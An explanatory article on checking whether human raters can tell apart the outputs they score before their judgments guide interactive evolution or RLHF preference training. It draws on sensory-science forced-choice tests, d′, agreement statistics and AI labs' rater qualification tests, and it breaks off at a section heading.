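# Checking that human raters can tell apart what they score, before their feedback guides interactive evolution or preference training

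## What rater discrimination is and where it enters training

Some AI systems are developed using human judgments. People called raters pick the outputs they prefer or score each one, and a program uses their answers to build the next version. Discrimination, as sensory scientists and psychologists use the word, is a rater's ability to tell items apart on the quality the organizers care about, such as the accuracy of a summary or the sweetness of a drink. A rater who lacks this ability can still fill in every score sheet with scores that look normal.

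### The two training loops

In ordinary evolutionary computation, a program breeds candidate designs, and a formula called the fitness function determines which survive. In interactive evolution, a person's judgment replaces the formula. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method, on subjects from melodies to fitting hearing aids. In each, the goal is something people recognize when they see or hear it but cannot write down as an equation.

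*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example of the loop. The program draws 20 random lists of numbers, and an image generator turns each list into a picture, say of a shoe. The user looks at all 20 pictures and selects the ones with promising features. The program keeps the selected lists and replaces the rest. Most replacements are offspring, which take each number at random from one of two selected parents and often receive some random noise (mutation). At least two are entirely new. The user then selects from the new set, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied.

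Takagi put the usual limit for interactive evolution at 10 or 20 rounds, because users tire. The method is still in use. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), nine students steered the evolution of simulated creatures, as a comparison for an AI model in the same role. Only the choices of the person or model guide the evolution. A user who sees no difference between two variants chooses between them at random, and the next generation descends from the one chosen.

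Preference training works on a larger scale, mostly on language models. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became famous with ChatGPT. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. If several raters judged the same pair, the designers combine their choices, for instance by majority. The designers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one raters would prefer. Finally, the language model (the "policy") writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly. AI now supplies some of the preferences, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that frontier labs still treat human preference data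 as a competitive advantage.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer i to answer j is i's share of their combined strength. If e^r stands for the strength, so that the score r can take any value, the formula is:

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

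Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The designers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they minimize −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice.

The formula has a score for each answer but no term for the rater. If raters split evenly between two answers, the fit pulls the two scores together, whether the answers are equally good or one contains a serious error that nobody noticed.

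### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Organizers tend to judge raters by whichever statistic is easiest to compute, and that statistic often measures something other than discrimination.

Severity is how harshly or leniently a rater scores overall. A harsh rater may rank every item correctly and still give them all low marks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) corrects for severity in ratings of hate speech with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. In this model, the log-odds that a rater chooses one response category over the category below it equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the survey question, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that category. Once the analyst has estimated severity, they can subtract it out. Severity matters even less when a rater chooses between two answers, because marking both down by the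 same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. However, correcting for severity can't recover a difference that the rater never perceived.

Range restriction resembles severity but does more damage. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, a paper on the scoring of clinical examinations, describes it as a rater avoiding much of the scale and giving everyone one of a few marks. The rater may see the differences between examinees perfectly well, but the scores don't show them.

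Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same side in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better", but 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" cases. The sample is small, but the pattern is what we would expect if small differences are near the limit of what people can perceive.

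*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for the same person. Most raters were more consistent than their baseline. Their inconsistency formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off between good and bad raters is the organizers' choice.

Agreement is how far different raters give the same answer to the same item. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters match, but some matches happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate the usual correction, Cohen's kappa, with two raters who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

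| | First rater: statement | First rater: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Second rater: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters match on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. Now suppose that each had labeled at random while keeping the same totals. Both would say "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 and "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6, which adds up to 0.54. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

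κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because kappa corrects for chance, it can be low even when raters agree on almost every item, if nearly all the items fall in one category. In *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance alone would have produced the same rate, so kappa was 0. With only one rejection in 200 items, the data hold almost no information on whether the raters could spot an item that deserved rejection, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were bad raters.

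Correlation can mislead in the opposite direction, overstating agreement, because it ignores constant differences in raters' severity. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) compares eight systems on the scores of three raters, whose averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations between pairs of raters were about 0.17, which the researchers at first reported as low but positive agreement. When they switched to Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient related to kappa that counts differences in severity, agreement fell to 0.014.

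Validity is whether the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Checking it requires comparing the scores with something outside the raters. In medical statistics, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "validity" for a rater's match with a gold standard and "reliability" for a match with another rater. Discrimination is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a rater may notice every factual error in an answer and still score it higher because its tone is friendlier.

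### Four raters, six answers

An invented example shows how some of the five properties can be present without the others. Four raters score six answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10. Only the organizers know how many factual errors each answer contains.

| Answer | Errors | Words | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 180 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 320 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
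| 3 | 2 | 240 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 150 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 290 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Average score | | | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Pairs in the right order, of 15 | | | 15 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Six answers make 15 possible pairs. Ana is a harsh rater who gives nothing above a 6, but she scores the more accurate answer higher in all 15 pairs. Ben guesses. Cleo and Dev can't judge accuracy, so they both prefer the longer answer. Length is almost unrelated to accuracy in this set, and they each get 7 pairs right, about the number expected by chance.

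Cleo and Dev agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1 over the 15 choices. Two copies of Ana would also have a kappa of 1, so agreement does not distinguish the two kinds of pair. It can even rank them in the wrong order. If Ana had a colleague who was just as perceptive but three points more lenient, the two would match on none of the six scores, while Cleo and Dev match on all six.

The organizers would make things worse by removing raters who disagree with the rest. Cleo and Dev each order 69% of pairs the same way as another rater, averaged over the other three. Ben's figure is 56%, partly by luck. Ana's is the lowest, at 47%, so she would be removed first, even though she is the only one who can do the job.

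Asking everybody to score the answers again would expose Ben, whose second set of scores would differ from his first. Cleo and Dev would pass, because they score by length and the answers' lengths wouldn't change. They can be caught only by comparing their scores with the column of errors.

Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two observers may share a prejudice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, add that raters may converge on surface cues only loosely related to quality. Length is probably one such cue. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to be weaker on the qualities most important for safety. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the biases that pass easily from preference data into the final model.

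Disagreement between raters is just as ambiguous. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses about mental health, and attributes their disagreement to different principles about what makes a good response rather than to error. This is plausible, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the ratings can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

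Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that agreement is a reasonable measure when raters apply the designers' own standards or report facts. When they represent the views of a population, there is no reason to expect much agreement.

### Nobody discriminates in general

Cleo would be an excellent rater if the organizers wanted raters to pick the longer answer. How well raters discriminate depends on who they are, which quality they are scoring and the range of items they see.

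Tasting panels routinely check whether their tasters can tell samples apart. *Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties*, a study of Italian cherries, sorted tasters into three groups for each attribute: those who discriminated and agreed with the panel, those who discriminated but disagreed, and those who did not discriminate. One taster told the cherries apart on bitterness but disagreed with the panel about it, which a single grade per taster would not have shown.

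How much the items differ matters as much. The tasters in *Effect of xylo‐oligosaccharides (XOS) addition on technological and sensory attributes of cookies* were well trained and repeated their own scores closely, but they separated the cookies poorly on saltiness and aftertaste, where the cookies were very similar. Ana faces the same risk. She can order answers that differ by a whole error, but that is little evidence that she can order two answers whose only flaw is subtle. As models improve, more comparisons will be this subtle, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) therefore predicts that raters will also have to improve if their feedback is to remain useful.

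The form of the question also affects how well raters tell items apart. Yang and colleagues generated legal work at three intended levels of quality and gave it to practicing attorneys. When the attorneys compared two documents, they recovered the intended order 66.9% of the time. When attorneys from the same pool scored documents against a list of criteria, they recovered it 54.2% of the time. The intended order came from the researchers' prompts, so an attorney who departed from it may have had a good reason. But the attorneys' ability to judge quality does not easily explain the gap between the two formats on its own.

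### When organizers can check

Organizers can first check raters before the work begins, using a screening test of pairs in which the better item is already known. The results yield measures such as d′, the perceived distance between two items in units of the rater's own noise, or the just noticeable difference, the smallest gap that the rater detects at a stated success rate. The choice of pairs is critical. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one, Cleo and Dev can get full marks by judging length alone, which they couldn't do if the answers in each pair were equally long.

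While raters work, organizers can plant check items among the real ones. Some have a known answer, and others are repeats that should get the same response both times. These items catch people like Ben, as well as raters who passed the screening test but have since grown tired or changed their standards.

After the judgments are collected, analysts can use them to estimate how harshly each rater scores, or look for choices that follow word count more closely than any known measure of quality. In preference training, these checks can still come in time, because the designers can drop or reweight judgments and refit the reward model. Mistakes are harder to correct in interactive evolution, where each choice determines which variants the program breeds next. Correcting an early one means returning to that generation and rerunning the later ones.

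## Forced-choice tests of whether a rater can tell two things apart

Organizers could test whether a rater can tell two items apart by showing both and asking whether they differ. The answer would depend partly on what the rater perceives and partly on how sure the rater wants to be before saying "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) discuss this second influence, known as response bias, in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*. In their example, a taster trying to identify slightly rancid samples among fresh ones reports rancidity in 68% of the rancid samples and, wrongly, in 30% of the fresh ones. A more cautious taster with equally good senses might report it in 39% of the rancid samples and 10% of the fresh ones. Counting only the rancid samples caught would make the cautious taster seem much less perceptive.

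In a forced-choice test, a rater can't hold back out of caution and must pick one of several items, even if they all seem the same. The organizers know which item is correct and how often a rater would pick it by guessing.

### The two-way, triangle and duo-trio tests

In a two-way forced choice, the rater gets two items and a question about a named quality, such as "Which drink is sweeter?" or "Which answer contains fewer factual errors?" A rater who guesses is right half the time on average.

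In a triangle test, the rater gets three items, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. A rater who guesses is right one time in three. Organizers don't have to name a quality for the rater to judge, which helps when a new recipe may have changed a product in some unexpected way. Two products, A and B, can be arranged in six orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB), and organizers normally use all six equally often.

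In a duo-trio test, the rater first tries an item labeled as the reference and then two coded items, one of which is the same as the reference. The rater picks the one that matches, or the one that doesn't, depending on the instructions. A guesser is right half the time. According to *Sensory analysis* (2025), a draft of the duo-trio standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the test is statistically less efficient than the triangle test but easier for the tasters. Much of the draft is about preventing tasters from using cues other than the difference being tested. Staff prepare the samples out of sight, label them with random three-digit numbers and use filtered light to mask any irrelevant difference in color. A taster who detects no difference must pick at random and write down that it was a guess.

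The null hypothesis is the same in all three tests: the rater is guessing. If so, and if the trials are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With n trials and guessing rate g, the formula is:

P(exactly x correct) = C(n, x) · g^x · (1 − g)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x trials out of n. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the observed score and every higher score. If the total is small, usually below 5%, they reject the idea that the rater was guessing. The same calculation works for a group. If 36 people each take one duo-trio test, at least 24 must answer correctly to reject guessing at the 5% level, a score that 36 guessers would reach about 3% of the time.

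The triangle and duo-trio tests both need two copies of the same item, which limits their use on AI output. Copies of a text are identical, unlike two sips of the same drink, so a rater could find the odd text out by comparing the words, without judging anything. The tests make more sense for pictures and sounds, for example to check whether a user of interactive evolution can tell two variants apart. For written answers, the two-way choice is the natural format, and it is also closest to what raters do in preference training.

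### Measuring perceived distance with d′

Suppose that an item seems slightly different each time a rater encounters it, and that these perceptions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages for two items, in these units, is d′. In a two-way choice, the rater picks whichever item seems higher at that moment. The variances of the two perceptions add up, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. This gives:

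P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2), and therefore d′ = √2 · z(P)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. For a rater who is right 75% of the time, z(0.75) ≈ 0.674 and d′ is about 0.95. Wichchukit and O'Mahony treat a d′ of 1, or 76% correct, as a rough threshold. When tasters say yes or no to single samples, as in the rancid example, d′ is z(correct reports) − z(false reports). Both tasters have a d′ of about 1, so they differ only in caution.

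The two-way formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. A 75% success rate corresponds to a d′ of 0.95 in the two-way formula, or a reward difference of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model.

Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, lists the corresponding formulas for the other tests. They give these success rates for the same perceived distance:

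| d′ | Two-way choice | Strongest of three | Duo-trio | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 76% | 63% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 88% | 78% |

A rater who gets 60% of triangle tests right is much better at telling items apart than one who gets 75% of two-way choices right on the same items, so ranking them by percent correct would put them in the wrong order.

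Correcting for guessing doesn't make scores from different tests comparable. For a rater with a d′ of 1, the usual correction, (observed − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate), gives 52% in the two-way choice and 13% in the triangle test. The correction comes from a model in which everybody either discriminates perfectly or guesses, an assumption Christensen calls almost always unreasonable. The 2021 edition of ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* added guidance on the d′ approach to a standard that had previously emphasized the guessing model.

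### The paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators

Tasters who can't find the odd sample among three often succeed when asked to pick the strongest of the same three. Sensory scientists called this the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators, because the same people seemed both able and unable to tell the samples apart.

Suppose a taster gets two weak samples and a strong one. Because of noise, the weak samples seem to have strengths of 2.0 and 3.5, and the strong one 4.5. If asked which is strongest, the taster answers correctly. If asked which is the odd one out, the taster looks for the two most similar samples, finds 3.5 and 4.5, and wrongly names the weak sample at 2.0. The second question is harder because it requires comparing the distances between samples, which noise disrupts more easily.

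Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They smelled sets of three paper strips dipped in solutions of a scented chemical and, on separate occasions, had to name the odd, strongest or weakest strip. At the highest concentration, the two groups found the odd strip 59% and 56% of the time. The same people were right 78% of the time about the strongest strip and 72% about the weakest.

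Converting these rates to d′ removes the advantage of the easier questions. The odd-one-out results become 1.94 and 1.75, and the others become 1.55 and 1.32. Frijters then fitted lines relating d′ to the logarithm of the concentration ratio, using all six concentrations. The average slope was 3.90 for the odd-one-out question and 3.56 for the other two, a difference well within the margin of error. Each percentage came from only 54 trials, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′, but little of the paradox remains after the conversion.

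Frijters also included sets of three identical strips. When asked to pick the strongest, participants chose the first strip 46 times out of 108 and the last only 22 times, because the nose adapts to a smell. Forced choice therefore doesn't prevent position effects, so organizers still need to vary the order of the items.

The paradox matters when interpreting results that look poor. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, 65 people each took six triangle tests on wines made with different yeasts. They were right 42% of the time, against 33% by chance, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1. If the wines differed mainly in a single quality and the researchers had asked about it by name, the same people would probably have been right about three times in four.

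The wine result was highly significant for the group because it included 390 trials, but we can learn much less from it about any one participant. Someone who is guessing gets at least four out of six triangles right 10% of the time, and someone with a true success rate of 42% does so only 21% of the time. Choosing individual raters therefore requires longer tests.

### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose organizers screen raters with 20 two-way trials and require at least 15 correct answers. By the binomial formula, a guesser passes about 2% of the time, and an able rater whose long-run accuracy is 75% passes about 62% of the time. If 50 guessers and 50 of these able raters apply, about 1 guesser will pass and about 19 able raters will fail.

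The organizers can lower the mark, lengthen the test or do both:

| Trials | Pass mark | Guessers who pass, of 50 | Able raters who pass, of 50 | Able raters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 1 | 31 | 19 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 | 39 | 11 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 45 | 5 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 29 | 21 |
| 40 | 27 | 1 | 45 | 5 |

With 20 trials, the organizers can keep more able raters only by letting in more guessers. If they double the trials and lower the pass mark from 75% to about 67%, they lose only 5 able raters and admit only 1 guesser. If they keep the mark at 75%, the longer test loses slightly more able raters than the short one. The able raters' true success rate is 75%, so many of them will score just below that mark however long the test is.

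The share of guessers among admitted raters also depends on the mix of applicants. If 90 of the 100 applicants were guessers, about 2 guessers and 6 able raters would pass the original test, so guessers would make up nearly a quarter of those admitted.

Real applicants have a range of true success rates. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, someone with a true rate of 65% passes about a quarter of the time, and someone with a rate of 85% passes 93% of the time. The organizers must therefore decide how good a rater has to be. An appendix by the US National Academies on selecting pilots with a vision test shows two separate cutoffs, one for the test score, which is a matter of statistics, and one for acceptable performance at the task itself, which is not.

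Some screening tests are too short to show reliably whether a rater can tell samples apart. *Application of Sensory Evaluation to Understand Fresh Apple Cultivar Acceptance in Kazakhstan* used a triangle test to decide whose apple ratings to analyze, and 27 of 28 participants found the odd sample. Someone guessing would pass a single triangle test one time in three. The paper also reports a d′ of 2.59, but in a triangle test that would produce only about 70% correct answers, not 96%. The value is close to what the formula for a two-way forced choice gives for 27 out of 28, so it may come from the wrong conversion.

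### Why failing does not prove inability

A rater who gets 14 of 20 right fails the original test, but this means only that the organizers couldn't rule out guessing. A 95% confidence interval for this rater's true success rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so the rater might be guessing or might be excellent. Even a score of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 73%.

Showing that a rater can't tell two things apart is harder than showing that they can. ISO's draft duo-trio standard addresses the same problem for products, such as when a company wants to show that a cheaper ingredient makes no noticeable difference. Because nobody can prove that two products taste identical, the company has to set the largest difference it would tolerate and then show that the real difference is smaller. ISO says this typically takes about 72 tasters, compared with 32 to 36 for detecting a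 difference. Similarly, to conclude that a rater can't discriminate, organizers need to specify a level of ability and run enough trials to rule it out.

Another option, which takes fewer trials, is to let everyone who fails try again with new pairs. If raters get two attempts to score at least 15 out of 20, guessers pass about 4% of the time and able raters about 85% of the time. From the 50 applicants of each type, the organizers would get 2 guessers and 43 able raters, and those who passed on the first attempt would take only 20 trials.

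A rater can also fail for reasons that more trials won't fix. The rater may have misunderstood the question, the "correct" answers may be wrong, or the test format may be at fault. For example, a rater with a d′ of 1 gets only 42% of triangle tests right but does fairly well when asked directly which item is stronger.

### Measuring the just noticeable difference

A pass mark shows whether a rater can tell apart two items that differ by a particular amount. To find the just noticeable difference, defined here as the difference at which the rater gets 75% of two-way choices right, organizers need pairs whose difference they can adjust.

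The most direct method is to prepare pairs with several sizes of difference in advance. For example, organizers could write pairs of answers in which one has one, two, three or four more factual errors than the other, and shuffle them so that the rater can't predict how hard the next pair will be. Suppose a rater is right on 61%, 70%, 79% and 86% of the pairs respectively. A curve through these points crosses 75% at about 2.5 errors, which is this rater's just noticeable difference. With 50 pairs of each size, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points, so even 200 judgments give only a rough estimate.

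By the same calculation, a d′ of 0.95 in Frijters's data for the questions about the strongest and weakest strips corresponds to one solution being about 1.85 times as concentrated as the other.

Taste researchers often measure a related quantity, the weakest concentration that a person can detect. In *New insights into the relationship between taste perception and oral microbiota composition*, participants received seven sets of three samples, each with two samples of plain mineral water and one with an added taste that became stronger from set to set. They had to pick the different sample, guessing when unsure. The researchers describe this as a three-way forced choice, but "Which is different?" is the question used in a triangle test. If participants took it literally, their thresholds would be higher than if the researchers had asked which sample tasted strongest.

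An adaptive staircase uses fewer trials because it adjusts the difficulty as the rater answers. It starts with an obvious difference, then makes the difference smaller after each correct answer and larger after each mistake. With steps of equal size, the staircase settles where half the answers are correct. In a two-way choice, guessing also gives 50%, so the staircase would drift down to differences that the rater can't perceive.

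The solution is to make the steps unequal. The staircase settles where the average movement is zero:

P(correct) × step down = P(wrong) × step up

For the staircase to settle at 75% correct, the increase in the difference after a mistake must be three times the decrease after a correct answer, such as 3 units up and 1 unit down. The difference eventually moves back and forth around the just noticeable difference. The organizers discard the early trials and average the values at which the staircase changed direction.

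Most of the trials are then near the rater's threshold, where they are most informative. However, a staircase relies on that threshold staying constant. If the rater gets tired or improves with practice during the test, the average mixes several thresholds. Written answers also lack an obvious quantity to adjust, since one factual error may be much easier to notice than another. Differences are easier to adjust in interactive evolution, because the organizers can often vary how much random noise separates one variant from the next.

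### How tasting panels choose and check their members

Food companies were choosing raters long before AI labs set qualification tests. ISO's *Sensory analysis — Selection and training of sensory assessors* (2023) describes a panel as a "measuring instrument" whose results depend on its members. Recruits begin as naive assessors, become screened assessors after passing sensory tests, and then train for particular methods. Some go on to become experts. ISO advises companies to avoid recruiting staff who are closely involved with the product, and to keep checking that panel members still meet the selection criteria.

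ISO's *Milk and milk products — Sensory analysis* (2023) gives a detailed example of a screening program that dairy companies may adapt. The program takes three sessions of 45 minutes to an hour. Candidates name smells such as vanilla and ammonia, identify basic tastes, and rank solutions by strength. One ranking task uses plain water and water with 5, 10 and 15 grams of sugar per liter. A candidate who only swaps two neighboring samples gets 3 points out of 4.

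The program also has eight triangle tests on milk powder, butter and cheese, with two sets of samples for each. Candidates earn 6 points for getting both sets right, 4 for one and 0 for neither. Guessers can easily earn points this way, because they get at least one of the two sets right five times out of nine. The total number of correct answers is more useful, because a guesser gets 10 or more of the 16 triangles right less than 2% of the time.

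ISO wants the samples in these tests to differ only in flavor or texture, so that candidates can't succeed by noticing something else. Organizers apply the same principle when they match answers for length. Every candidate also gets the samples in the same order, whereas in product comparisons ISO varies the order so that position effects cancel out.

Screening tests only what candidates can do on the day. For panels that score products on a scale, ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Guidelines for the measurement of the performance* (2021) covers methods for checking discrimination, repeatability and agreement. An assessor discriminates if their scores separate the products. Analysts usually test this with analysis of variance, which compares how much an assessor's average scores differ between products with how much their repeated scores for the same product vary. Suppose a taster gives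 three drinks average scores of 3, 5 and 7. The differences probably reflect real discrimination if the taster's repeated scores for each drink stay within half a point, but they might be luck if the repeated scores vary by four points.

Repeatability is what earlier paragraphs called self-consistency. Agreement has a slightly different meaning here. ISO defines it as finding the same differences between products, so Ana and her more lenient colleague agree perfectly. ISO treats constant harshness separately, as "assessor bias".

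Panel leaders can check these properties in a dedicated test or during the panel's routine work. For routine work, ISO recommends using only attributes on which the panel as a whole separates the products. If hardly anybody can tell two cheeses apart on bitterness, an assessor who disagrees with the others about how bitter they are hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

Cleo and Dev would do well on all three measures in routine work, where nobody knows the true order of the items. ISO prefers to certify individual assessors with a dedicated test, which can include known differences.

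### Noticing a difference and knowing which item is better

A rater who passes a triangle test has noticed some difference, but not necessarily the one that matters. Someone might tell two generated portraits apart by their background color and still not know which has the more realistic hands. Triangle and duo-trio tests don't measure the size or direction of a difference.

In a two-way test with a known better answer, the rater has to tell the two items apart and also pick the better one. A guesser gets 3 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 780 tests, so a rater with 3 correct answers can almost certainly tell the items apart but is using the wrong standard. Perhaps the rater prefers confident answers, and the confident answers in the test contain more errors. Organizers could miss this if they look only at d′, because Christensen's method sets it to zero for any score below the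 guessing rate. Such a rater may need clearer instructions, whereas a guesser needs easier pairs or a different job.

Stating a preference doesn't seem to help people detect differences that they can't otherwise perceive. Some experiments appeared to show that it does, because participants were more consistent when they said which sample they preferred than when they looked for the odd one out. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice* attributes this gap to the same statistics that explain the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators. When the researchers gave the preference task the same decision structure as the odd-one-out task, participants did no better at it.

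People who perceive no difference will still state preferences if asked. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) warns that their choices are due to chance and bias the results of product tests. Offering a "no preference" option doesn't reliably fix this. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, 100 consumers compared fruit drinks with 7% and 8% sugar, and potato chips with full and reduced salt. In the preliminary results, fewer than 30% chose "no preference", and they included both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't. A "tie" button in preference training probably has the same weakness, since a rater may press it after seeing a difference they don't care about, or pick a favorite after seeing no difference.

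Organizers therefore need to test discrimination and preference separately. ISO's draft rules out asking tasters about preference right after a duo-trio test, because the choice they just made may bias their reply. A two-way test can check both whether raters perceive a difference and whether they pick the better answer, provided one answer is objectively better. Neither choice is correct when raters pick the more moving of two poems, so a forced-choice test can show only whether they perceive a difference.

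## Qualification tests before preference labeling begins

A forced-choice test needs a correct answer for every item. Sensory scientists know the answer because they mixed the samples themselves. AI developers rarely do, since no instrument measures how good a summary or a piece of advice is, and most have used their own judgments as the answer key. A high score then shows that a rater agrees with the developer, but it is evidence that the rater can tell better outputs from worse ones only if the key is accurate.

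### How AI developers have chosen their raters

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts. Their choice matched a researcher's 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on a summarization task, where guessing would give 25%. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), so the difficulty of the comparisons explains only part of the raters' disagreement with researchers.

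OpenAI selected raters more carefully for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. Applicants then compared summaries from a shared set as paid training, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, but did not publish either threshold or the number of applicants. The test measured agreement with the researchers, and partly how quickly applicants could learn the researchers' preferences.

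For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted raters who would notice sensitive content. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four selection criteria. Applicants flagged toxic, sexual, political or otherwise sensitive text, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. Both tasks had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7 for quality, and stated which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final selection subjectively and chose about 40 raters, a figure that *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) repeats, but they don't say how many people applied.

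Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives the most detailed pass marks:

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers | Agreement with Meta on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
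| 4 | Writing responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average score above 4 |

The second and third tests mostly measure agreement with Meta. The grammar and comprehension questions presumably have correct answers, but a rater can have perfect grammar and still miss a false claim. Meta doesn't report how many people it tested or accepted.

Later projects have used similar methods. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, applicants corrected flawed outputs and wrote better ones. They then went through a calibration phase, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough moved on to the actual annotation. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, tested online raters on ten conversations between students and tutors. Raters had to confirm or reject the risk category attached to each conversation. The pass mark was 8 out of 10, which a guesser would reach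 about 5% of the time, and 24 of 33 people passed. A separate test for undergraduates came closer to measuring whether raters could tell items apart, because they had to distinguish sound science questions from flawed ones, and some of the flaws were factual errors.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected a dataset of preferences from several countries. Raters completed ten training tasks. The organizers removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests, and also read the raters' written reasons for their choices. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but a careful rater who can't tell two answers apart could pass them.

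### An answer key made of opinions

Coyne argues that testing raters against the designers' own labels treats the raters as an extension of the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. If the raters' job is instead to catch factual errors, the designers' opinion is only a substitute for the facts. If the researchers who wrote the answer key were also biased toward long answers, Cleo and Dev would pass and Ana might fail.

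Even an unbiased key can be noisy. On the summaries for which OpenAI had the most data in 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, that each researcher finds it with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

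a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

This gives a ≈ 0.84. A rater who always recognized the better summary would therefore match a single researcher only 84% of the time. A rater as accurate as the researchers would match 73% of the time and would fail a test with a 75% cutoff more often than not.

The calculation is rough, because some pairs are harder than others and researchers probably share some of their mistakes. Still, it suggests that Meta's third test was easier than OpenAI's comparisons or had a more accurate answer key, since its pass mark works out at 87%. Discussion can help correct a key, and it raised agreement among OpenAI's researchers to about 95%, but it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else.

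OpenAI also tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with others, and its reward model didn't improve. This is weak evidence against selecting for agreement, because the worst applicants had already failed the training and excluding more raters left less data. But it suggests that a stricter pass mark on the same test would have helped little.

### From 200 applicants to 12

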